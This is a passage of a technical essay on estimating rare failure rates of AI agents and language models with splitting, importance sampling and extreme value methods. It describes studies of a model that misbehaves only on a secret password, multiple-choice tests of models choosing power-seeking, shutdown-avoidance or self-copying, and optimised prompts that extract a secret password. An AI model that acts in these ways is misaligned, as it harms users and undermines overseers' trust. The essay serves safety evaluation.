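The ideal progress score for a run is the committor, the probability that the run will end in failure from its present state. Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, found that results could deviate significantly from theory with other scores, but not with the committor. A tester can't know the committor in advance, because its value at the start of a run is the probability they are trying to estimate. But they can approximate it by restarting runs many times from a sample of saved states, much as Shen and colleagues did to locate agents' mistakes, and recording which features of a state predict failure.

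The number of risky commands would be a poor score for the deletion, because it would rank a run with five such commands and a sound backup above a run with two and no backup. A missing backup should raise the score from the beginning, even though it comes last among the component events. If nobody has maintained a customer's backups, that is already true when the run starts, and no number of restarts after the delete command will change it. If a tester leaves the backup until the final stage, the fraction measured there will depend on the few accounts whose runs happened to pass the earlier stages.

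When several routes lead to the failure, Bréhier and colleagues recommend a score that keeps each route's share of the surviving runs about the same from level to level. In their particle example, distance from the starting point worked much better than horizontal position because it gave runs on both routes a reasonable chance of surviving. They also advise testers to repeat the estimate with different scores. The procedure is unbiased for every score, so if two scores give confidence intervals that do not overlap, the tester needs more repetitions. In the hardest setting they tried, the intervals still did not all overlap after six million repetitions. Agreement between two scores is encouraging, but both may have missed the same route.

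### Starting states written by hand

If no run reaches a milestone, the tester can write a transcript in which the agent has already reached it and start the next stage from there, as Phuong and colleagues did. The measured rate then depends on a situation that a person invented. In the agent-script task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and continuing from those gave the estimate of 0.1%. Starting the second stage from a solution written by a person raised the estimate to 4.3%. The rate in full runs was 1%. In other early experiments, hand-written solutions biased the results in both directions.

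Similar errors are likely with dangerous behaviour. A person might write a tidy transcript with a clear plan, when the agent would have reached that point confused, after several failed commands. Or the transcript might be so alarming that the agent stops, although it would have continued if it had reached that state gradually.

The tester can measure this bias at an earlier stage, where both kinds of starting state are available. If the agent reaches the next milestone three times as often from hand-written states as from states it reached itself, the rates measured from hand-written states at later stages could be off by a factor of three or more. The tester should identify any such stage used in an estimate and give a range for its rate.

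Hand-written states are still useful for testing whether the agent would ever take the next step. If it issues the delete command in 30 of 100 attempts from a plausible state, the developer knows that the agent's restraint offers little protection there. Testers can also reach a difficult stage by having an expert choose among several actions that the agent proposes (expert best-of-N), but this changes the probabilities, so they have to correct for it by reweighting.

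## Making the failure common and reweighting it

In importance sampling, the tester changes the system so that the failure becomes common, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the change. In splitting, by contrast, the tester waits for the agent to take each step towards the failure on its own. The altered system, which statisticians call the proposal, can be a retrained copy of the agent, the same agent with an expert choosing among its actions, or the same agent working on a riskier mix of tasks.

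### Why reweighting works

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the original agent produces a particular run $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the proposal produces it. Let $F(y)$ be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum of $p(y)$ over all failing runs, and multiplying and dividing by $q(y)$ leaves it unchanged:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_y p(y)\,F(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,F(y).$$

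The last expression is an average over the proposal's runs. The tester therefore makes $N$ runs of the proposal, gives each failure the weight $w(y) = p(y)/q(y)$, and divides the total weight by $N$:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,F(y_i).$$

This estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal has some chance of producing every failing run that the original agent could produce. If the proposal can never produce some of them, the estimate omits them and is too low on average by their combined probability under the original agent.

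Suppose the original agent deletes a customer's data once in a million runs and the proposal does so in 20% of runs. If the proposal makes every failing run 200,000 times as likely, each failure has a weight of 1/200,000. A thousand runs of the proposal will contain about 200 deletions, so the estimated failure rate is $(200 \times 1/200{,}000)/1{,}000$, or one in a million. The relative standard error is about 6%, and direct counting would need 250 million runs to match it.

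The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original agent. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the failure rate, but it shows what to aim for. Yang and colleagues divide the squared relative error of an estimate into two parts:

$$\frac{\text{variance}(\hat P)}{P(\text{failure})^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

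Here $r$ is the proposal's failure rate, and $\chi^2$ measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original agent's. $\chi^2$ is zero if the proposal makes every failing run more likely by the same factor. The first part shrinks as failures become more common. The second can be very large even when nearly every run fails, because the proposal may mostly produce failures that the original agent rarely produces.

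### A path that the proposal misses

Suppose the agent can delete the data by two routes. It issues an open command to erase the database in 0.1 runs per million, and it deletes the data through what looks like a routine cleanup in 0.9 runs per million. A tester who has thought only of the first route builds a proposal that takes that route in 20% of runs and leaves the second as rare as before.

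A thousand runs of this proposal will contain about 200 open deletions, each with a weight of 1 in 2 million. The estimate is 0.1 per million, ten times too low, and the tester calculates a relative error of 6%. The estimator is still unbiased because the proposal could produce a cleanup deletion, but the chance of that in 1,000 runs is less than one in 1,000. That deletion would have a weight of 1 and raise the estimate to about one in 1,000. These rare, large estimates make the average over all possible samples correct, but more than 99.9% of samples give an underestimate with a small calculated error. The true relative error is about 3,000%, barely better than direct counting with the same number of runs.

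The usual diagnostic does not detect this. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted runs that would contain about as much information as the weighted ones:

$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For 200 failures with equal weights, the effective sample size is 200. If one failure weighs as much as the other 199 together, it falls to about 4, a sign that the estimate depends heavily on a single run. In the example, all the observed weights are equal, so the effective sample size is as high as it can be. Yang and colleagues point out that the measured effective sample size can remain high even when the mismatch between the two mixes of failures is arbitrarily large, because the runs that would reduce it have not been sampled.

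If the tester knows about both routes, half of the runs can come from a second proposal that takes the cleanup route 20% of the time. The tester then calculates each run's weight using the average of the two proposals' probabilities, whichever proposal produced the run. Each route now accounts for about 100 of the 1,000 runs, with weights of one in a million for open deletions and nine in a million for cleanups. The estimate is one in a million, with a relative error of about 8%. The tester can use a fault tree to list the routes and include at least one proposal for each minimal cut set, but a route missing from the tree will probably be missing from the proposals too.

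Mixing in runs of the original agent is an easy precaution. If half of all runs come from it, no weight can exceed 2, so a missed route can't produce an absurdly large estimate. But the missed route appears in those runs no faster than it would in direct counting.

### Expert best-of-N and the wrong weight

Even a proposal that covers every route gives wrong answers if the weights are wrong. Expert best-of-N, which Phuong and colleagues proposed along with their milestone method, is an example. At each step the agent proposes several actions, which the tester sorts from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number $i$ on the list, the method multiplies the estimated probability of success by

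$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}.$$

Phuong and colleagues derived this factor from information theory, as a measure of how much the expert helped. Højmark and colleagues point out that the procedure is a form of importance sampling, so the factor should be $p/q$. If every proposed action is good, the expert's choice hardly changes the agent's behaviour, so the right weight is close to 1. But the information-theoretic factor is at most one half, even when the expert accepts the first action on the list.

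The error compounds with every step. In the simplest task, the agent had to submit the number 1, then repeatedly double it and submit each result. GPT-3.5 completed the task 96% of the time, but expert best-of-N estimated its success rate at 0.4%, which is almost exactly (1/2)^8.

| Task | Success rate in full runs | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Double then double | 96% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% |
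| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% |
| Agent script | 3% | 0.8% |

The estimates were too low for all ten tasks. Each came from at most three assisted runs, so they were noisy, but chance cannot explain gaps this large and all in the same direction. No conversion formula can correct the estimates, because adding a trivial step to a task, such as printing a greeting, halves the estimate but barely changes the real success rate. With enough such steps, an easy task gets the same estimate as a hard one. Ten trivial steps would make the estimate for a dangerous task about 1,000 times too low.

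A different procedure would give correct weights. The expert marks every acceptable action among, say, 16 proposals, and a random draw picks one of the marked actions. The weight for that step is the share of proposals that were acceptable, so it is 1/4 if four were acceptable and 1 if all 16 were. On average, each acceptable action then counts as much as it would in ordinary sampling. With the original factor, an expert who took the third action on the list would get 1/12. The result still covers only failures reached through actions the expert accepts, so an expert who doesn't recognise the cleanup route will miss it.

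### Why long runs are hard

The probability of a language model's whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight of a run is therefore a product too:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(\text{token}_t \text{ given everything before it})}{q(\text{token}_t \text{ given everything before it})}.$$

Small differences between the two models accumulate over these $T$ factors. Suppose the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two models typically differ by about 10% in the probability they give to a token. If the factors are independent, the logarithm of the whole weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1\sqrt{T}$. The weights are then roughly lognormal, and the effective sample size is about $e^{-\sigma^2}$ times the number of runs.

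| Tokens in the run | Standard deviation of the log weight | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 10 | less than 1 in $10^{43}$ |

At 1,000 tokens, 100,000 runs contain about as much information as five equally weighted ones. On average, half of the total weight comes from about one run in 1,300. A tester who makes 1,000 runs has a 46% chance of getting none of these high-weight runs, and will then usually underestimate the rate. The measured effective sample size would also be misleading, because it can never be less than 1. With 1,000 runs, it is therefore at least 0.1% of the runs, more than 20 times the true share.

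The tester can check the weights without extra runs by averaging them over all of the proposal's runs, including the harmless ones. The average should be about 1. An average of 0.2 would mean that the sample lacks the heavily weighted runs or that the tester has calculated the weights wrongly. An average near 1 doesn't rule out a missed route. In the two-route example, the cleanup deletions contribute less than one part in a million to the average, so missing them would barely change it.

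Uneven changes ruin the estimate as they accumulate, so the tester should change as few tokens as possible. Angell and colleagues take the first part of each answer from the altered model and the rest from the original one, so the later tokens have factors of exactly 1. If only the first 50 of 1,000 tokens come from the altered model, the effective share in the example rises to 61%. But this helps only if the early tokens largely determine whether the failure happens. That is more plausible for an answer that either refuses a request or begins to comply than for an agent that deletes data at step 80.

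A tester can also start from a saved state late in a run. Yang and colleagues note that a longer fixed input adds no factors to the weight, because only newly generated tokens contribute them. A tester could therefore use splitting to reach a state where the agent has wide permissions, then use importance sampling for the next few decisions.

### Tool outputs and hidden probabilities

An agent's run also contains text that the agent did not write, such as file contents and error messages. Nobody knows the probability of a particular error message, but the tester doesn't need it. Given the same history, each tool response is equally likely under the original agent and the proposal, so its probability appears in both $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ and cancels, leaving only the agent's own tokens to contribute to the weight. Angell and colleagues give the corresponding formula for conversations in which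 a simulated user replies to the model, but they tested only single answers.

The cancellation works only if both versions of the agent run in the same environment. If the tester changes the environment, the weight must be multiplied by another factor. Suppose that 1% of customers have no usable backup, and that the agent deletes these customers' live data once in 10,000 runs. That gives one irrecoverable deletion in a million runs overall. The tester can assign half of all test runs to accounts without backups and give those runs a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. In 10,000 runs, the expected number of irrecoverable deletions rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The tester should draw these accounts at random from the real ones that lack backups, so that if such accounts also tend to have wide permissions, the sample reflects that.

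A tester can reweight the accounts without anything from the agent's developer. It is harder to reweight the agent's own output, because the tester has to know the probability of every token under both models. If a model reasons before it answers, this includes the tokens in its reasoning, even if the judge reads only the answer. Many commercial providers hide both the reasoning and the probabilities. The method of Angell and colleagues also needs the model's weights to build the proposal, so the developer may be the only one who can use it.

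Dorman and Gillman use a method that needs only the model's completions and a numerical score for how close each one is to the rare behaviour. The tester takes a completion, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The new version replaces the old one if it scores higher, but only some of the time if it scores lower. Repeating this produces samples from a tilted distribution, in which the model's own probability for each completion is multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. The model's probability cancels when the tester calculates a completion's weight, so the weight depends only on the score and some constants that the tester estimates from the samples. However, the provider has to let the tester restart a completion partway through.

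They tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens, as many as for direct sampling, they estimated the probability of text far rarer than any that direct sampling had found. Estimates for the rarest text still changed considerably when they doubled the sampling length, so they trust only the order of magnitude.

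Unexpectedly, many of the least readable sampled stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned this text quite a high probability once the repetition had begun. Someone who had built a proposal by hand to produce long words and long sentences would probably have missed this pattern.

### Tests on language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to random inputs. Their proposal distributions favoured inputs that brought the model closer to choosing a rare target token. The test they introduced used tiny models and target tokens whose true probabilities they knew, and it limited each method to 65,536 inputs. Parulekar and Liu later used the same test for GA-AMLS.

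An alternative to importance sampling multiplies probabilities as though events were independent. One version splits the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every sample of one part with every sample of the other, which turns 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones. In a comparison, both approaches did better than direct sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two.

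Wu and Hilton were nevertheless more interested in the second approach, because importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the behaviour. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password, the search will probably not find the password and the estimate will be zero. They also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities before scoring the methods. A tester estimating the rate of a real failure would not know those probabilities, so the scores may overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice.

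Angell and colleagues studied the randomness in a model's answers to a fixed request. They built their proposals with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations to make a chosen kind of output more common. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers, but these were less like the original model's, so the weights varied more. They therefore tried many settings on a tenth of the requests and chose the one whose output was closest to the ideal proposal. For all five models they tested, the chosen setting had the lowest error of those they compared.

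Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would have a 5% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviour.

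The comparison cannot confirm estimates of much lower rates, because the reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per request. The researchers left out requests whose samples contained no harmful answer. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 would have only a 10% chance of being included, and its reference value would then be at least ten times too high. The paper also reports estimates too low to check by direct counting. For one request, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was five in a trillion, and rewording the request raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the same request and 14% for one rewording. Wording may affect the rate that much, but an estimate could also be near zero because the proposal missed the model's usual route to a harmful answer.

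The language model that judged which answers were harmful can also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, it adds about 100 per million to the estimated rate, however good the proposal is. That is 100 times a true rate of one in a million. These false alarms are easy to find because harmless runs usually have much larger weights than real failures, so the tester can check the flagged runs with the largest weights by hand.

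### Events as rare as one in a billion

Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behaviour to build their proposals, and there may be none for a failure that nobody has observed. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, doesn't need them. It trains a copy of the model to increase a substitute signal, which should make the failure more likely, and penalises the copy for departing from the original at each token. If the penalty is too weak, the copy concentrates on a few ways of failing and the estimates are far too low. If it is too strong, the copy rarely fails. The method therefore adjusts the penalty during training according to the effective sample size.

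The substitute signal can be broader than the failure. If the failure is an agent gaining wide permissions and then deleting data, the signal could reward the delete command alone, because every such failure includes one. Runs with the command but without the permissions waste samples but don't bias the estimate. A signal that leaves out some routes to the failure is much worse, because the copy will produce too few runs that take those routes. In a preliminary test, the errors grew as the signal became broader or narrower than the failure.

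The researchers tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens, chosen because the researchers could calculate the true probabilities. At every position in an ordinary output, the model gives a probability for each possible next token, including those it doesn't choose. Adding up the chances that the target first appears at each position gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even if the target never appears. With about a million outputs, this estimate was accurate to around 1% for events as rare as one in a billion.

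For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in outputs of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Including the time to train the copy, the method took about 37 minutes on one processor and direct sampling took 25 days, so the method was about 950 times faster. It was more than 800 times faster for all three output lengths. With only 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of 15 of the truth. An error that large could still change whether a developer considers an agent safe enough to release.

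Yang and colleagues measured errors in factors of ten because the average squared relative error is misleading for rare events. The squared relative error of an estimate that is too low can never exceed 1, while that of an estimate that is too high has no limit. For a one-in-a-billion event, a method that always estimates zero would score 1, while direct counting with 128 samples would score about 8 million. In their tests, the estimates for one event were consistently too low, yet that event showed the largest improvement over direct counting by this measure.

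They also compared Iterative Unalignment with Dorman and Gillman's method on five single-token events, giving the latter about 1.4 times as much computing time.

| True occurrences per billion outputs | Iterative Unalignment | Dorman and Gillman's method |
|---|---|---|
| 616,000 | 619,000 | 600,000 |
| 11,500 | 7,500 | 7,400 |
| 1,784 | 2,423 | 0 |
| 118 | 94 | 0 |
| 14 | 13 | 0 |

Rewriting the ends of completions never produced the three rarest tokens, so the estimates were zero. Yang and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the standard checks suggest that the sampling has run long enough. They ran the comparison themselves and did not tune the rival method for each event, so its original developers might have got better results from it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid training a proposal.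 They use a method related to splitting, which moves samples of the original model towards promising partial outputs.

Single tokens are a favourable case for Iterative Unalignment, because the substitute signal can be the probability of the target token itself. Ten of the events required three particular words to appear within ten tokens, which is closer to a failure that needs several component events. When the words had to appear in a fixed order, the gain for the rarest event was 35 times, including training time. When any order was allowed, the largest gain was 11 times, because the copy had to cover six possible orders. For events more common than about one in 20,000, training the copy took more time than it saved. The three-word events were less rare than the single tokens, which explains part of the smaller gain. But the any-order event with the largest gain needed about 4,100 samples,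 while much rarer single tokens needed about 350 for the same accuracy in outputs of the same length.

None of these studies tested an agent that uses tools, and an agent's run can easily contain thousands of tokens. During training, Iterative Unalignment aims for an effective sample size of 10% among the failures. If it only just met this target over 50 tokens, and the weights kept spreading at the same rate, the effective share after 1,000 tokens would be $0.1^{20}$. The results do not show such a steep decline between 10 and 50 tokens, perhaps because the penalty discourages changes at every step. Researchers could test whether this holds in progressively longer runs by trying the method on a failure common enough to count, such as the overwritten files discussed earlier.

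## Extrapolating from near misses to failures not yet seen

Splitting and importance sampling only work if some runs end in failure. A tester who has never seen the failure can score each run by how close it came, measure how quickly runs become rarer as the score rises among the highest scores, and extend that pattern to the point where the failure would occur. Direct counting gives the same upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 runs without a failure, whether the agent often came close to deleting the data or never did.

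### Heinrich's ratio

The simplest way to use near misses is to assume they occur in a fixed ratio to serious accidents. Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and, in the 1930s, proposed the best-known ratio of 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury for every major injury. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, describe how this "safety triangle" became a cornerstone of workplace safety, along with the belief that minor and major accidents have similar causes. If both ideas held for AI agents, a developer could estimate the number of deletions by dividing the number of near misses by 300, and could halve deletions by halving near misses.

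Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because the original data are not available. Critics also argue that fatal accidents often happen without any minor incident to warn of them. Studies comparing the causes of minor and severe accidents have reached conflicting results.

Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on records from more than 27,000 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Each permanently disabling injury at a mine was associated with 6.6 times the odds of a fatal accident there the following year, and each reported incident without injury with 8% higher odds. When the researchers adjusted for hours worked and the other kinds of incident, the odds were only 37% and 2% higher, and injuries of intermediate severity had no clear effect. Much of the original link therefore arose because large mines have more accidents of every kind, which is a form of the pseudodependence found in tennis.

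The number of incidents at each level also depends on what people have to report. In the mine records, injuries that led to missed workdays outnumbered incidents without injury by 4.5 to one, the reverse of Heinrich's triangle. This is presumably because mines have to report only certain kinds of incident in which nobody is hurt. Counts of an agent's near misses would depend just as much on definitions. If a developer adds a check that blocks delete commands, the log will fill with blocked commands while deletions become rarer, and any ratio calculated from the old logs will be wrong.

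### Estimating crashes from near-collisions

Road-safety researchers have largely replaced the fixed ratio with a measurement of how close each incident came to a crash. A common measure is the time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, so a value of zero is a crash. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists as advantages that this approach needs no accident records and no fixed ratio, but notes that it assumes the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed.

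The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. One of its main results is that observations beyond a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the distribution of ordinary observations (within fairly broad conditions). If the failure lies a distance $d$ beyond the threshold, the share of near misses that reach it is

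$$P(\text{failure given a near miss}) = \left(1+\frac{\xi d}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how quickly the tail thins, and the shape $\xi$ describes whether the thinning speeds up or slows down. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-d/\sigma}$. When $\xi$ is negative, the tail ends at some point, and failures beyond it never happen.

Suppose that a camera at an intersection records 1,000 conflicts a week with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. A crash is then 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold. If $\sigma$ is 0.15 seconds, the expected number of crashes depends on the shape as follows:

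| Shape $\xi$ | Share of conflicts that are crashes | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 2.4 |
| −0.05 | 1 in a million | 0.05 |
| −0.1 | none | 0 |

With 1,000 conflicts, the 95% margin of error on $\xi$ is about 0.06, so a week of video would not be enough to reliably distinguish 16 crashes a year from one crash in 20 years.

Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, compared this kind of estimate with police records. They filmed three intersections in Queensland, Australia, in daylight for four days each. They used the closest approach in each traffic-light cycle to estimate how many rear-end crashes would happen in five years under the same conditions.

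| Intersection | Estimated crashes | Interval for the estimate | Recorded crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appleby–Stafford | 4.7 | 0 to 32 | 6 |
| Beaudesert–Granard | 10.4 | 0 to 31 | 16 |
| Logan–Kessels | 6.0 | 0 to 30 | 9 |

The estimates put the intersections in the right order, and each is within a factor of 1.6 of the recorded number, which is impressive for four days of video. But all three are too low, and their intervals are so wide that each is consistent with both zero crashes and 30.

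Other checks gave mixed results. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) found estimates from 250,000 kilometres of driving "reasonable" compared with rear-end crash statistics. *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies* (Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud) reproduces a graph of estimates for 12 American intersections. The graph leaves out one intersection because its estimate was 387 collisions in four years and the scale stops at 50. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2017) reports that different measures of closeness to a collision lead to significantly different conclusions from the same data.

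### Simulated near misses and simulated crashes

An AI developer would probably have to collect near misses in a simulated environment. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tried the equivalent with traffic. They simulated the morning rush hour at five intersections in Leeds with a model trained on recordings of human drivers. The forecast was consistent with the real crash rate at all five intersections when they fitted each one-hour simulation separately and averaged the results, but at only three when they pooled the hours before fitting.

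Counting the simulated crashes directly gave far worse results. The simulation implied 47,304 crashes a year at one intersection that actually had fewer than three. The model had presumably learned from many near-collisions but hardly any crashes, so it imitated only the near-collisions well. A language model that simulates an agent's tools could have the same weakness, because its training data probably contain many more routine errors than irrecoverable losses.

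The agreement at all five intersections may be partly luck. As printed, Liu and colleagues' formula leaves out the number of conflicts beyond the threshold, which makes the forecasts too low, and treats every hour of the year as a rush hour, which makes them too high. An older simulator, in which cars follow fixed rules, produced conflicts in irregular clusters instead of a smooth tail, and every forecast from it was either zero or statistically invalid. A tester should therefore plot the near misses before fitting a model to them.

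### The Gumbel-tail method

For a language model, the elicitation probability can serve as the measure of closeness. Two requests may both produce 100 harmless answers when one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues use this difference to forecast the riskiest inputs in a deployment from a much smaller evaluation set. Their Gumbel-tail method works as follows, with natural logarithms throughout:

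1. Draw $m$ inputs at random from the kind the deployed model will receive, and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each. The model's token probabilities sometimes give this directly. Otherwise it takes repeated sampling, which importance sampling can make cheaper.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Rank the scores. The share of all inputs that score above the $i$-th highest is roughly $i/(m+1)$.
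4. Fit a straight line, $\log(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
5. Find the score that one input in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability, $p_n = \exp(-e^{-\psi_n})$. (The version printed in the paper has the sign of $b$ reversed.)

The line is straight if the scores have the same kind of tail as the Gumbel distribution, one of the three limiting forms in extreme value theory. Treating the line as straight therefore assumes that the shape parameter $\xi$ is zero. The tester doesn't have to estimate $\xi$, but the forecast will be wrong if the real tail has a different shape.

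Suppose that the worst 1 in 100 inputs has an elicitation probability of $e^{-12}$, or about 6 in a million, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has $e^{-9}$, or about 12 in 100,000. This tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies $-\log p$ by 9/12. If the straight-line trend continues, every further tenfold increase does the same. The worst 1 in 100,000 is two tenfold increases away, so its $-\log p$ is $9 \times (9/12)^2 \approx 5.06$, and its forecast elicitation probability is $e^{-5.06}$, or about 0.6%.

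| One input in | $-\log p$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% |
| 1 million | 3.80 | 2.2% |

The riskiest input's elicitation probability is not yet a failure rate, but the same line provides one. The share of inputs with $-\log p$ below $x$ is $0.01(x/12)^8$, and averaging the elicitation probability $e^{-x}$ over all inputs gives

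$$0.01 \times \frac{8!}{12^8} \approx 0.0000009,$$

or about one failure per million queries. Roughly two thirds of those failures come from inputs at or beyond the 1-in-1,000 level, and an evaluation set of 1,000 contains only one such input on average.

The forecast is also sensitive to the few highest scores. If the worst 1 in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of $e^{-10}$ instead of $e^{-9}$, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would fall from 0.6% to 0.1%. At $e^{-8}$, it would rise to 2.9%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

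### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They compared the forecasts with those from a lognormal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

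| Quantity they forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a chosen elicitation probability | about 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Probability of at least one target output (from 1,000 inputs) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which would be far too large for most safety decisions. But 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so much of the average must come from a minority of very large misses. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, which may be its more important advantage for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

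Most of these tests used a proxy for harm, the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence of instructions or one revealing keyword within it, because the researchers could calculate this from the token probabilities. A model could word the same instructions in many other ways, so the probability of the sentence may be far below the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each request and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, though outputs that show up in a few hundred samples are not very rare.

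Jones and colleagues also forecast "misaligned actions", which they tested by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, with 100,000 different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer had an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The model only chose between two written options, which may be a poor guide to what it does as an agent with tools.

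The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set, and both came from the same pool of requests. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of queries but could not test that.

### A kind of input that the evaluation set lacks

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse where the forecast errors come from. Some of the error comes from chance variation in the highest evaluation scores. With ten scores, this variation tends to make the forecast slightly too high, which fits the slight overestimates Jones and colleagues noticed in another experiment. If the tail is heavier than a straight line implies, the forecast will tend to be too low. The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of input missing from the evaluation set, because the fitted line then describes only the other inputs.

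Suppose that, in the worked example, one input in 10,000 is of a different kind, with an elicitation probability of 50%. An evaluation set of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none of these. In that case, the tester would still forecast an elicitation probability of 0.6% for the worst 1 in 100,000 inputs, when the true figure is at least 50%, and would estimate about one failure per million queries instead of 51. The tester could not detect the problem from the ten highest scores, which could still lie on a perfectly straight line.

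Schwarzer and Niekum found severe underestimates with real prompts too. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

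If common inputs contain little information about rare ones, a better way of drawing the line won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its riskiest inputs fall on the line. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They then use the evaluation set to forecast the deployment's highest scores, and adjust the model to reduce the error.

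A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore adjusts a score only if the adjustment would lower it.

They tested this version on a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. Most attempts to extract the password were moderately difficult to resist, and 0.32% used text optimised to break the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these optimised prompts, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. For passwords the model had not trained on, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. In a second test, an agent had to cross a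 grid while avoiding rare layouts full of traps. The error fell by a factor of 14, but training the agent to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. Correcting the forecasts with a formula fitted to the training tasks raised these factors to 52 and 26 respectively.

On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

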